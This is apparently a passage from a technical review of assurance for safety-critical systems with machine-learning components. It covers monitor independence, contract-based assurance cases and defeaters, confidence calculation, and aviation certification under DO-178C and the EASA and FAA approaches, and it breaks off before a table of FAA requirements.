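A monitor may fail together with the component it supervises. If both use the same camera, mud on the lens can hide an obstacle from both, and the monitor will report no violation. Brat and Pai therefore require that the conditions that make the main system fail do not also disable the monitor or the backup. Running a second copy of the same software does not meet this requirement. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where software faults shared by identical copies are the dominant common-cause concern and the established defence is to use different designs.

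A lidar monitor kept completely separate from the learned components has no lane information, so it may brake for a car parked in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the monitor use the learned lane detection. Under the rule they prove, the monitor may use a learned function only if that function neither feeds the supervised component nor depends on it. If the function fed the supervised component, one fault could cause errors in both the component and the monitor.

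The guarantee covers only the case where obstacle detection fails by itself. If lane detection fails too, the system is more likely to fail with a monitor that uses lane detection than with a separate monitor. Suppose every fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each connection. The probability of a system failure is then 75% without a monitor, 62.5% with a monitor that uses lane detection, and 50% with a separate one.

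The rule does not solve the problem of the muddy lens, because it counts two functions as independent even if they use the same camera, and the study assumes that no sensor fails. Engineers have to deal with shared sensors separately, for example by giving the monitor a different type of sensor and checking that rain or a power failure would not disable both sensors.

The other common objection is that stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. The backup in Perception Simplex can only brake to a halt, and its guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

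One option is to provide several backups and choose among them according to what still works. Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo do this in *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP* for trucks that follow each other closely and exchange data by radio. A truck keeps a gap of at least 5 m if no more than three messages a second are late or missing, and at least 10 m if four to six are. If more than six are, it relies on its own sensors and keeps at least 20 m. If those sensors become unreliable too, it keeps at least 30 m. They also propose that after some failures each truck should drive to a parking place instead of stopping on the road.

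These contracts would still need a proof that each gap is safe. They allow trucks with maximum braking from 5 to 8 m/s². From 80 km/h, a truck that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 31 m, while one that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 49 m. If the truck with weaker braking followed 5 or 10 m behind the other, they would collide even if both braked at the same moment, unless the front truck limited its braking to what the rear truck could match.

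## Building, challenging and updating the assurance case

The assurance case combines the contracts, the proof that they compose, and the evidence for each component into one argument that an outsider can follow and dispute.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, in one of two notations. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) has a symbol for each of the three parts of a case. In CAE, an argument is a single rule that leads from evidence or lower claims to the claim above them, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses "goal" for a claim and "solution" for an item of evidence. It also has symbols for assumptions, justifications, the strategy that splits a goal into subgoals, and context, such as what counts as a dry road. An "away goal" refers to a goal that another part of the case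 supports, so each component can have its own argument.

### From contracts to claims

*Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*, by Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, provides GSN patterns that turn contracts into goals. To show that a system meets a requirement, engineers argue that a contract expresses the requirement correctly and that the contract holds. To show that the contract holds, they argue that it is complete enough, that its assumptions hold, and that its division into component contracts is correct. They then repeat the argument for each component.

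Applied to the vehicle that must stop at least 5 m from a stationary obstacle, and with the claims that any proof leaves open added, the case looks like this:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The requirement is adequate: 5 m is enough, and no other hazard needs a requirement here | hazard analysis and review |
| The contracts express the requirement correctly | review by someone who did not write them |
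| The component contracts together imply the system contract | proof |
| The speed limiter meets its contract | proof about its code, tests on the vehicle |
| Perception meets its contract | tests in clear weather |
| The braking controller meets its contract | proof about its code, brake tests |
| The model is faithful: the real vehicle slows by at least 6 m/s² after at most 0.2 s | track tests |
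| The tools that checked the proofs are sound | the tools' records, a repeat with a second tool |
| The road is dry, the weather clear and the obstacle in view from 42.4 m | limits on where the vehicle may drive, monitors |

A proof does not establish the claims about the requirement, the model and the tools. Suppose engineers measured the braking on a level track. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration from 6 m/s² to about 5.5 m/s² and lengthens the braking distance from 33.3 m to 36.3 m. In the worst case, the vehicle stops about 2 m from the obstacle instead of 5 m. The proof is still correct, but none of the contracts mentions slopes.

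A claim that a model is faithful may need an assurance case of its own. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes one being built for a simulation of UK airspace in which AI air traffic controllers train. Its top goal is that the simulation has enough accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses. Accuracy means how closely its output matches recorded data, and fidelity means whether it represents the relevant parts of the airspace in enough detail and behaves plausibly. Radar positions arrive every six seconds, during which an airliner flying at 230 m/s covers about 1.4 km. Data this coarse may be good enough for planning routes but not for judging a near miss. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the simulation meets the goal. So far the case sets out the evidence they must produce and the thresholds that evidence must meet.

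Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter form of CAE, makes such claims harder to overlook. It originally allowed only five kinds of step. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "the vehicle brakes safely" becomes a margin of 5 m. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as a model in place of the vehicle. Decomposition splits a claim over components, hazards or periods of time. Calculation derives a value from other values, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to an artefact. A step can have a side-claim that states when the step is valid. When a model replaces the vehicle, the side-claim is that the model is faithful, and that claim needs its own support.

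### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it supports | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | a property of every behaviour of a model | the model, the written property, the tool | the real system does something the model leaves out |
| Test | behaviour in the tested conditions, or a bound on the failure rate | representative and independent runs of the same version | most runs break the contract's assumption, or rare failures never occur |
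| Simulation | the same for a simulated system, including situations too dangerous to test | the realism of the simulator | simulated wet roads have too much grip |
| Analysis of hazards, code or timing | a list of hazards, or the absence of a specified fault | a complete search of the right configuration | analysts miss a hazard, or a new compiler changes the timing |
| Field data | how often conditions and failures occur in real use | full reporting, the same version, similar use | nobody reports near misses, or the traffic changes |
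| Supplier statement | a guarantee the buyer cannot check | the supplier's own evidence and conditions | the component breaks the guarantee within those conditions |
| Process record | the fact that people carried out a review or other activity | their competence and independence | people go through the steps and miss the fault |

Each of these first establishes what somebody measured, which may differ from what the case needs. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with the US Army Air Force's efforts to decide where to add armour to its aeroplanes in the Second World War. Aeroplanes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where there were no holes, rather than on the fuselage as the figures seemed to suggest, because the figures left out aeroplanes that had not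 come back, including those with heavy engine damage. A perception log has the same flaw if it records only approaches on which the network reported an obstacle, since it contains no missed obstacles.

Evidence also varies in how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. The statistician I. J. Good measured this by the logarithm of P(E | C) / P(E | not C), which compares how likely the evidence E is if the claim C is true and if it is false. Suppose 95% of correct programs and 90% of faulty ones have a signed review record. The record multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only 1.06. If 95% of correct programs but only 10% of faulty ones pass a test campaign, passing it multiplies the odds by 9.5. Starting from even odds, the record raises the probability that the program is correct to 51%, and the tests raise it to 90%. A second campaign of the same kind would add less,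 because a faulty program that passed the first is likely to pass again. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers to add a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

### Reusing a component with its evidence

A modular assurance case gives each component its own argument and links the arguments through their stated assumptions and guarantees. Ideally, a supplier could deliver a component with a finished argument that every buyer could insert into a larger case. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, explain why this rarely works, using the example of software that estimates the fuel level in heavy road vehicles.

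Their main objection is that hazards belong to systems. The estimator "has neither mass nor energy" and cannot hurt anyone on its own. But a driver who trusts a wrong fuel reading may run out, and some large vehicles become uncontrollable when the engine stops. A supplier who does not know the vehicle can only guess which guarantees its safety will require.

For example, one component converts a tank-level sensor value *f* into a percentage with the formula 100 × (*f* − *f*_min) / (*f*_max − *f*_min), rounded down and limited to the range from 0 to 100. With *f*_min = 200 and *f*_max = 3,800, a value of 1,100 gives 25%. If a broken wire pushes the value to 4,095, the component reports a full tank. The component satisfies its contract in both a stationary generator and a lorry, but the false reading might be a nuisance in the generator and could cause an accident in the lorry.

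Graydon and Bate also argue that nobody can show that a list of assumptions is complete, so a buyer who has checked every stated assumption must still analyse the component's safety in the new system.

Much of the evidence does not transfer either. If the buyer recompiles the source code for a different processor, they have to rerun the tests, because the compiler may introduce faults. Memory use also changes, because the same integer variable may take 16 bits on one processor and 32 on another. Execution time depends on the compiler, the clock rate and the processor's cache, so a supplier's timing figure is useful for choosing a component but not for certifying a system.

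Graydon and Bate propose adding two fields to each contract, one for the confidence that the evidence justifies and one for whether the contract is settled or still a design target. A contract might guarantee a maximum of 4 KiB of program memory with one named compiler and processor, and mark the figure "informative only". They also propose splitting the component's argument in two. One part contains evidence that is valid wherever the component is used, such as a review showing that the test plan covers the requirements. The other is a template with gaps where the buyer inserts new test results.

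Sljivo and colleagues address a different part of the problem, which is that one component may behave differently in different systems. They distinguish strong contracts, whose assumptions every user must satisfy, from weak contracts, which apply only where their assumptions hold. Their example is a component that moves the arm of a wheel loader to a preset position. It has four weak contracts:

| Loader | Extra assumption for a correct arm command |
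|---|---|
| can drive fast, fixed position | speed sensor works |
| can drive fast, adjustable position | speed sensor works and stored position is correct |
| slow only, fixed position | none |
| slow only, adjustable position | stored position is correct |

The loader in the study reaches 70 km/h and has a fixed position, so only the contract in the top row applies. The buyer can then select only the evidence attached to that contract. If engineers move each weak contract's assumption into its guarantee, a tool can check all four contracts at once. This check alone does not show which contract applies, so the tool must also test each assumption.

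On the AMASS platform, which a European research project produced, engineers model the architecture and contracts in CHESS, check the contracts with OCRA and store the argument in OpenCert. An add-on then generates a GSN fragment for each component and joins the fragments with away goals. ScenicProver also generates an assurance case from its contracts. Sljivo's thesis, *Assurance Aware Contract-Based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (2018), connects the contract-based method with the car industry's rules for components developed before anyone knows which vehicle will use them.

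These tools organise evidence well, but they do not answer Graydon and Bate's main objection. The loader's hazards, such as the arm moving at high speed, came from a safety analysis of the loader. The generated argument contains the goal "the contract is sufficiently complete", which people still have to support. The study shows that the method works on one real design, but it does not measure how much effort the method saves.

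Components that each meet their contract can still interfere with one another. A car's speed control and stability control may work correctly alone but conflict on a slippery road. *Model-Based Compositional Reasoning for Complex Systems of Systems (SoS)* (Aiello, Rodes and colleagues, 2016) therefore requires a separate argument that neighbouring components do not interfere, along with arguments that each component fits its context and that the whole system is compatible.

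### How a reviewer challenges the case

A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by their target. The braking case could face one of each:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false: "On a 5% downhill slope, the vehicle stops only 2 m from the obstacle."
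- An undermining defeater questions the evidence: "The reference sensor in the perception tests was itself wrong by up to 1 m."
- An undercutting defeater questions the inference: "Of the 500 test approaches, 480 took place in fog, so the results do not support a claim about clear weather."

In Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a doubt to any point in the argument. Until someone resolves it, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one. Investigation either dismisses the doubt or turns it into a precise defeater with its own argument. If that argument succeeds, the defeater is sustained and the developers must change the case and perhaps the system. The affected claim still counts as unsupported, not as false, because a flaw in an argument does not prove that its conclusion is false.

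The developers would have to sustain the defeater about slopes. They could exclude steep roads from the operational design domain, or raise the braking threshold from 44.4 m to 47.3 m and require obstacles to be in view from 45.3 m. Either way, they would revise the contracts and rerun the proof. They could then mark the defeater as refuted and keep it in the case, so that later reviewers who think of slopes can see how the problem was resolved.

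Some defeaters are false alarms, and developers can answer them with a defeater against the defeater. For example, if a reviewer suspects that the checking tool accepted an invalid proof, the developers can respond that an independently written tool reached the same result. Developers may also accept a doubt as residual if they can show that it is negligible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these rules to a published case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in that case, that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, had a defeater, and the case did not settle whether the developers would remove the problem or accept it. If such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove it, the case fails.

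Bloomfield and Rushby would stop work on an assurance case only when developers and reviewers are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. They also want every step to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be too. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes the usual practice as inductive, with lower claims that support the upper one without ensuring it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such a step is either a fallacy or lacks a subclaim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their rule does expose unstated claims, such as "the hazard list is complete". But they suggest supporting that claim with a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, diligently performed, which cannot guarantee completeness. The uncertainty therefore remains, though reviewers can now find and challenge it.

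Finding good defeaters takes imagination and experience. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collects defeaters from public assurance cases as a starting point, and *CoDefeater* tested in two case studies whether language models could suggest new ones.

### Defeater cards

A reviewer who joins later needs to know why colleagues raised a defeater and why they closed it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for recording this information. Its card has fields for what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it arises, and how the team responds. The card also records a version number, a status (such as open, mitigated or residual) and the remaining risk.

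One of their example cards concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The case rests on the claim that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft because it combines radio reports, radar and a camera. According to the card, the sensors sometimes disagree, and the software then switches back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The argument relied on the combination of sensors as a safeguard, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors.

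The card lets readers check the proposed remedy against the problem. The listed causes include radar clutter, partly hidden aircraft, glare and cloud. The remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which helps only with glare. The card also records that some drones cannot use the remedy, that the risk of missed aircraft remains, and that its status is still "open". A one-line defeater such as "unless the sensors disagree" would have left out all of these details.

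Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers record many trivial defeaters, resolve them all and leave out the serious ones. A card can show that developers handled a defeater badly, but not that they left one out. Gohar and colleagues have published 12 further cards from seven systems but have not yet tested the cards with users.

### The dispute over numbers

The simplest way to put a number on confidence is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation for this, in which 3|4 means that developers have resolved three of four defeaters. As Graydon and Bate point out, this measures confidence only if there are no other defeaters. If a reviewer finds six more, 3|4 becomes 3|10, even though the system hasn't changed.

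Other methods give each piece of evidence a probability and use these to calculate confidence in the claims it supports. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 of these methods and got implausible results from every one by altering its inventors' examples. In one, lowering confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

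Bloomfield and Rushby have changed their own method. They used to multiply the confidence in all the subclaims, or add up the doubts, so the result fell with every additional piece of evidence. Twenty subclaims at 99% each gave 82%. They have withdrawn both formulas for general use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, instead choose a formula according to how the subclaims relate:

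| Relation between subclaims | Confidence in the claim above | Example |
|---|---|---|
| independent evidence for the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
| one body of evidence contains the other | the higher value | 95% and 90% give 95% |
| each covers a separate share of the risk | weighted average | 90%, 95% and 80%, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
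| every subclaim is necessary | the old product | 95% and 90% give 85.5% |

They then multiply the result by the confidence in the side-claim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. If assessors are only 90% confident that the two are independent enough, the result falls to 89.5%, less than testing alone gave. This seems too low, because even if the two overlapped completely, the second row of the table would still give 95%. A fairer figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

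The choice of formula matters a great deal for contracts. Bloomfield and Rushby mention decomposition over components as a case where the weighted average is suitable. But if the safety proof uses every component's contract, one failure invalidates the conclusion. With three contracts at 95% confidence each, the average is 95%, the product is 85.7%, and adding up the three 5% doubts leaves 85%. A team with a compositional proof should use one of the two lower figures.

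Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that assessors should calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. Nobody could accept a hazard list with 0.01% confidence, so the calculation would never begin. This reply deals with the extreme examples but is less convincing for moderate ones. Graydon and Holloway took two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%, and split the stronger one into ten at 95% each. The average rose to 90.9% without new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because each of the ten pieces would deserve less confidence than the whole. Their objection is reasonable, but it relies on assessors to lower their estimates by the right amount.

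They also acknowledge that practitioners in several surveys and interviews showed little enthusiasm for such numbers. They recommend the method for comparing arguments and finding weak points, and leave it to practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough.

### Following a retrained network through the case

Suppose the team retrains the perception network to recognise a new type of road barrier. The contracts show where the change can spread:

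| Part of the case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Requirement, contracts and the proof that they compose | survive if the contract for perception stays the same |
| Speed limiter and braking controller | survive if the new network does not take processor time or memory from them |
| Perception test results | no longer valid, so the team repeats the tests |
| Labelled test images | still usable if nobody trained the network on them |
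| Field data | frequencies of weather and traffic survive, error rates do not |
| Time from camera image to report | needs a new measurement |
| Monitor thresholds | need recalculation, because they depend on the spread of the network's errors |
| Refuted defeaters | reopen if the answer relied on the old network's results |

If the new network's errors stay within 2 m, the team has nothing more to do. If they reach 2.5 m, the team can reject the network or change the contract. Changing the contract raises the braking threshold from 44.4 m to 44.9 m, so the team has to revise the braking controller, renew its evidence and rerun the composition proof. The speed limiter's evidence remains valid. New barriers may also be a hazard, for example if they are too low for the lidar monitor to detect, so someone has to review the hazard analysis even if every contract holds.

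This procedure assumes that the team knows about the change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications use a language model that another company runs and may update without notice. The application's owner cannot freeze the version that the case describes. A contract does not solve this problem, though repeatedly testing the model against it may reveal a change.

### Regenerating the argument automatically

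Updating the assurance case by hand is slow, and people make mistakes when they copy results. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework that covers design, operation and later changes. So far they have built the design part, for a robot that measures radiation at four waypoints in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one.

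They used two model checkers. FDR4 checks the logic, for instance that the safety controller never gets stuck, a check that involved 209 states. PRISM, which the TaxiNet study also used, calculates figures such as the chance that the robot completes its route or enters a forbidden zone. Whenever someone saves the file of PRISM properties, their program PRISM2GSN reruns PRISM, reads the results and writes a new GSN argument with one goal for each property, linked to the formula and the result.

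People still link the FDR4 results by hand and add the notes that connect a goal with a monitor or estimate the cost of renewing its evidence. The argument updates only when someone saves the property file, so a new error rate in the robot's model does not reach the argument until then. Many properties specify a probability to calculate but set no limit for it, so a goal can state a 90% chance of success without establishing that 90% is enough.

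One property shows why a person must check that a formula expresses its requirement. In the property's description, warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode. The formula requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in cautious mode while radiation is at warning level. A controller that ignored the first warning and obeyed the second could satisfy the formula, and a correct controller would fail it if a run could end without any warning. Rerunning the program would not reveal the mismatch, because it would copy the same description and result into the argument each time.

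Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to handle later changes by sorting goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renewing the evidence in order of cost and safety importance. During operation, a monitor would reopen a goal when an assumption fails or confidence falls below a set level, such as 0.95. They leave the monitors, learned components and the automatic analysis of changes to future work, so the program could not yet carry out this update for a retrained network.

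## Obtaining approval in aviation

An aviation authority decides whether a product complies with the regulations, and does not normally judge a free-form assurance case. Developers usually show compliance by following standards that the authority already recognises. For software, the main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it.

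An aviation certification standard lists objectives, and a team earns certification credit for each activity that meets an objective. A team with a compositional proof therefore has to identify which objectives the proof meets and plan other work for the rest.

### From hazards to assurance levels

Safety engineers first ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or misbehaved. The worst effect determines the design assurance level, and the level determines how many objectives apply. For software on a large airliner, the scheme looks like this:

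| Level | Worst effect | Tolerated rate per flight hour | DO-178C objectives (needing an independent check) | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 (30) | every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 (18) | both outcomes of every decision |
| C | major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 (5) | every statement |
| D | minor | 10⁻³ | 26 (2) | no requirement |
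| E | none | no limit | 0 | no requirement |

The "No Entry" sign alert that Pai studied belongs at level D because the pilots are still watching for the signs. If an aircraft used the same detection network to stop by itself, with nobody watching, the network might need level A, because a missed sign could put the aircraft on an active runway.

The rates apply to system failures. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software, and its levels measure only the rigour of development. Even a much better statistical bound than the 94.59% for the simulated car would not meet any of the standard's objectives.

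### What DO-178C requires

Developers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then into source code, and finally into the object code that the computer runs. At levels A to C, they must trace each step to the one before, so that the code implements every requirement and nothing else. At level D, they need to trace only as far as the high-level requirements.

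Testers derive tests from the requirements, then measure which code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

Suppose a program warns the crew if the aircraft is on the ground and either a door is open or the brakes are hot. One test that triggers the warning executes the warning statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test without a warning. Level A needs evidence that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes four tests:

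| On the ground | Door open | Brakes hot | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first and second rows isolate the effect of being on the ground, the first and third isolate the effect of the door, and the last two isolate the effect of the brakes. Trying every combination would take eight tests.

### Where a proof can replace a test

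DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers meet many verification objectives by proof instead of by review or test. What a proof can do depends on the step:

| What developers must show | Can a proof show it? |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements satisfy the system requirements | yes, if both are in a formal notation |
| Architecture and low-level requirements satisfy the high-level requirements | yes |
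| Source code satisfies the low-level requirements | yes |
| Object code satisfies the requirements | yes, if the proof is about the object code or the team shows that the compiler preserves the proved property |
| Object code works on the actual computer | no, this needs tests on that computer |

A compositional proof fits naturally in the second row. If the low-level requirements are the contracts of the software's parts, proving that these contracts together imply the high-level requirement directly meets that row's objective.

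For this credit, DO-333 requires the notation to have a precise mathematical meaning and the method to be sound, so that it never reports a false property as proved. Developers must also describe and justify every assumption in the analysis. An assume-guarantee proof with an undischarged assumption therefore doesn't qualify, even if a tool has checked it.

A proof does not execute code, so coverage measurements cannot apply to it. Where proofs replace tests, developers must instead show that the analysis fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or extraneous functions. Completeness matters because a program can do more than its requirements specify. If the only requirement for the sign alert were "when the detector confirms a sign, the alert sounds", an alert that never stopped sounding would satisfy it, so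 the requirements must also state when the alert stays silent.

Authorities had credited proofs even before DO-333 existed. Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs for software on the A380.

### Qualifying the tools

A proof tool with a fault could approve a faulty program. DO-330 sets out how developers qualify a tool, which they must do if they rely on its output without checking it. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, explains that the level of qualification depends on the tool's possible effect on the software's development and on the level of the software itself. The levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

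| Use of the tool | Software at level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| checks the software, and its result also justifies dropping some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| only checks the software, so it could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model checker that replaces a manual review usually falls in the bottom row. It moves up a row if the team also uses its result to leave out something else, such as code that protects against a fault the tool has ruled out. At TQL-5, the team states what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it in the team's own working environment. TQL-4 adds evidence about how the tool's makers specified and developed it. The requirements at TQL-1 are about as demanding as those for level A flight software.

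Separate checking can reduce this work. If a solver outputs a proof and a small independent program verifies that proof, the team can rely on the checker instead of qualifying the solver. In the crosswind example, nothing checks Marabou's answer, so a team seeking credit would have to qualify both Marabou and the Vehicle compiler.

The same principle applies to AI tools. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. Claude Code, which wrote the Lean proofs for the inspection drone, could therefore remain unqualified if a qualified checker verified the proofs.

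### Accepting modules one at a time

Older aircraft had a separate computer for each function. In integrated modular avionics, programs from several suppliers share computers, which makes this the part of aviation practice closest to compositional assurance. RTCA's guidance for it, DO-297 from 2005, divides the work into six tasks:

1. acceptance of a module, such as a processor with its operating system
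2. acceptance of an application that runs on it
3. acceptance of the integrated avionics system, off the aircraft
4. integration into the aircraft
5. changes to a module or application
6. reuse of an accepted module or application in another system

Acceptance means the authority agrees that a part meets its stated requirements. It counts as credit towards approval, but the authority approves only the installed system, after the fourth task. An accepted module therefore needs further work before it can go into another aircraft. This is consistent with Graydon and Bate's objection that hazards are properties of systems.

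The scheme depends on robust partitioning, which prevents one program from using another's memory or processor time. A level D program can then share a computer with a level A program without having to meet level A requirements.

Suppose a computer repeats its schedule every 100 ms and gives 40 ms to the displays, 20 ms to fuel management and 10 ms to a cruise adviser. If a new fuel program finishes within 20 ms, the evidence about the other two programs remains valid. If it needs 25 ms, the supplier has broken its contract, even though 30 ms of the schedule is unassigned. The integrator must then revise the schedule and renew the evidence that depends on it.

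DO-297 provides for this kind of staged evidence. Even with a proof of composition, though, the integrator still has to verify the assembled system, including how it behaves when the failure of a shared module disables several functions.

### Why neural networks do not fit

Bezzecchi and colleagues list the points where machine learning breaks this scheme, one of which is traceability. Engineers can require a network to recognise a "No Entry" sign from 50 m, but nobody can identify which weights implement that requirement or which requirement a given weight serves.

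Coverage measurement also fails. A conventional program takes different branches for different inputs, but a network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. A single test exercises every neuron to some degree, so it can achieve 100% coverage even if the network is badly trained.

The trained network may also differ from the one used in flight. Engineers train on powerful computers, often with software unsuited to an aircraft, and then convert the network for a small onboard processor. DO-178C is difficult to apply because it relies on people writing down the software's behaviour before building it, whereas a network's behaviour comes from correlations in data. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the outputs are still neither random nor unpredictable.

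SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the industry's own gap analysis, examined whether existing standards suit machine learning and set out what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient by themselves.

A contract solves part of the problem, because the requirement derived for TaxiNet's readings is explicit and testable, and engineers can trace it up to the limit of 8 m from the centreline. The contract does not help them trace the requirement down to the weights, so the authorities have looked for other evidence about what happens inside the component.

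### Europe: objectives for the learning process

EASA decided to write its guidance before approving applications. The second issue of its concept paper, from 2024, sets objectives but states that they are not yet definitive guidance. EASA can refer to these objectives in the special conditions it sets for individual projects until formal rules exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that several manufacturers had applied on this basis and that the first approvals were expected by the end of 2025.

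EASA sorts AI applications by how people and the system share the work. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it cooperates with one, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels A to E.

The central idea is learning assurance, meaning planned activities that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Among other things, developers must:

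- show that the training, validation and test data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative
- measure performance on independent data
- give quantified bounds on how well the network generalises to new inputs
- show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour
- provide explanations suited to engineers and to users, and record data for monitoring and accident investigation

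A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse the network may perform in use than in tests. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*) to the error rate measured on *n* independent samples, where 1 − δ is the confidence. With 10,000 images, a measured error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, this adds 1.9 percentage points, so the true error rate on images from the same source is at most 2.9%. Reducing the added margin to 0.1 points would take about 3.5 million images.

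Developers must also show coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) quote the guidance, which requires "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" to the necessary level of completeness. They point out that the guidance does not specify how to demonstrate that level.

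Their own method divides each variable into intervals, removes combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, and requires at least one test in every remaining combination. They tried it on VCAS, the simplified collision avoidance system for which Christensen and colleagues built a safety net. For example, two aircraft 1,000 ft apart in height with five seconds to closest approach will be at least 467 ft apart when they pass if their vertical closing speed is at most 6,400 ft/min, so no test needs to cover that case. The method reduced the number of combinations by about 60% and listed the regions that still lacked tests.

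The result depends heavily on the choice of intervals. With 100 intervals for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's climb rate, 60 for time and 9 for the previous advice, there are 55.3 million combinations before any reduction. The 1.97 million recorded states could cover at most 3.6% of them. The study instead used a single interval for the other aircraft's climb rate and another for the previous advice, leaving 192,000 combinations. A test set could then reach 100% coverage while omitting most of the other aircraft's possible climb rates. Stefani and colleagues say that their figures are mainly meant to demonstrate the process, and that testing every region is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

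Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, observes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them, which leaves room for proofs. Using a solver to verify a property throughout an interval would provide stronger evidence than testing one point inside it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors and formal analysis of networks among the methods that EASA is exploring as means of compliance.

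### The exclusion of levels A and B

EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline with supervised learning, and only where no part of the machine-learning component needs assurance level A or B. It does not lower the required level merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

This affects teams that plan to surround a network with a monitor and a backup. Under ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, if a catastrophic failure would require errors in two independent parts, one part can be at level A and the other at level C. A taxiing system might therefore combine a level C network with a level A monitor and backup. The team would have to show in the safety assessment that the parts are independent. They would not be independent if they shared a camera. The team would also have to persuade the authority to accept the argument for a learned component.

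If developers move the network to a different processor or change its development environment, the guidance also requires them to analyse which objectives the change affects. The earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

### The United States: one application at a time

The FAA began work on machine learning around 2021 or 2022 and chose to learn from individual applications first. Its 2024 roadmap favours existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and starts with functions whose failure would do little harm. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which do not change after deployment, from "learning" systems, which do. Initial approvals will cover only learned systems.

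Where existing rules do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance and record it in an issue paper. In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics of the deployed model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the model meets them. The right-hand column below gives invented requirements for a program that advises pilots on cruising altitude:

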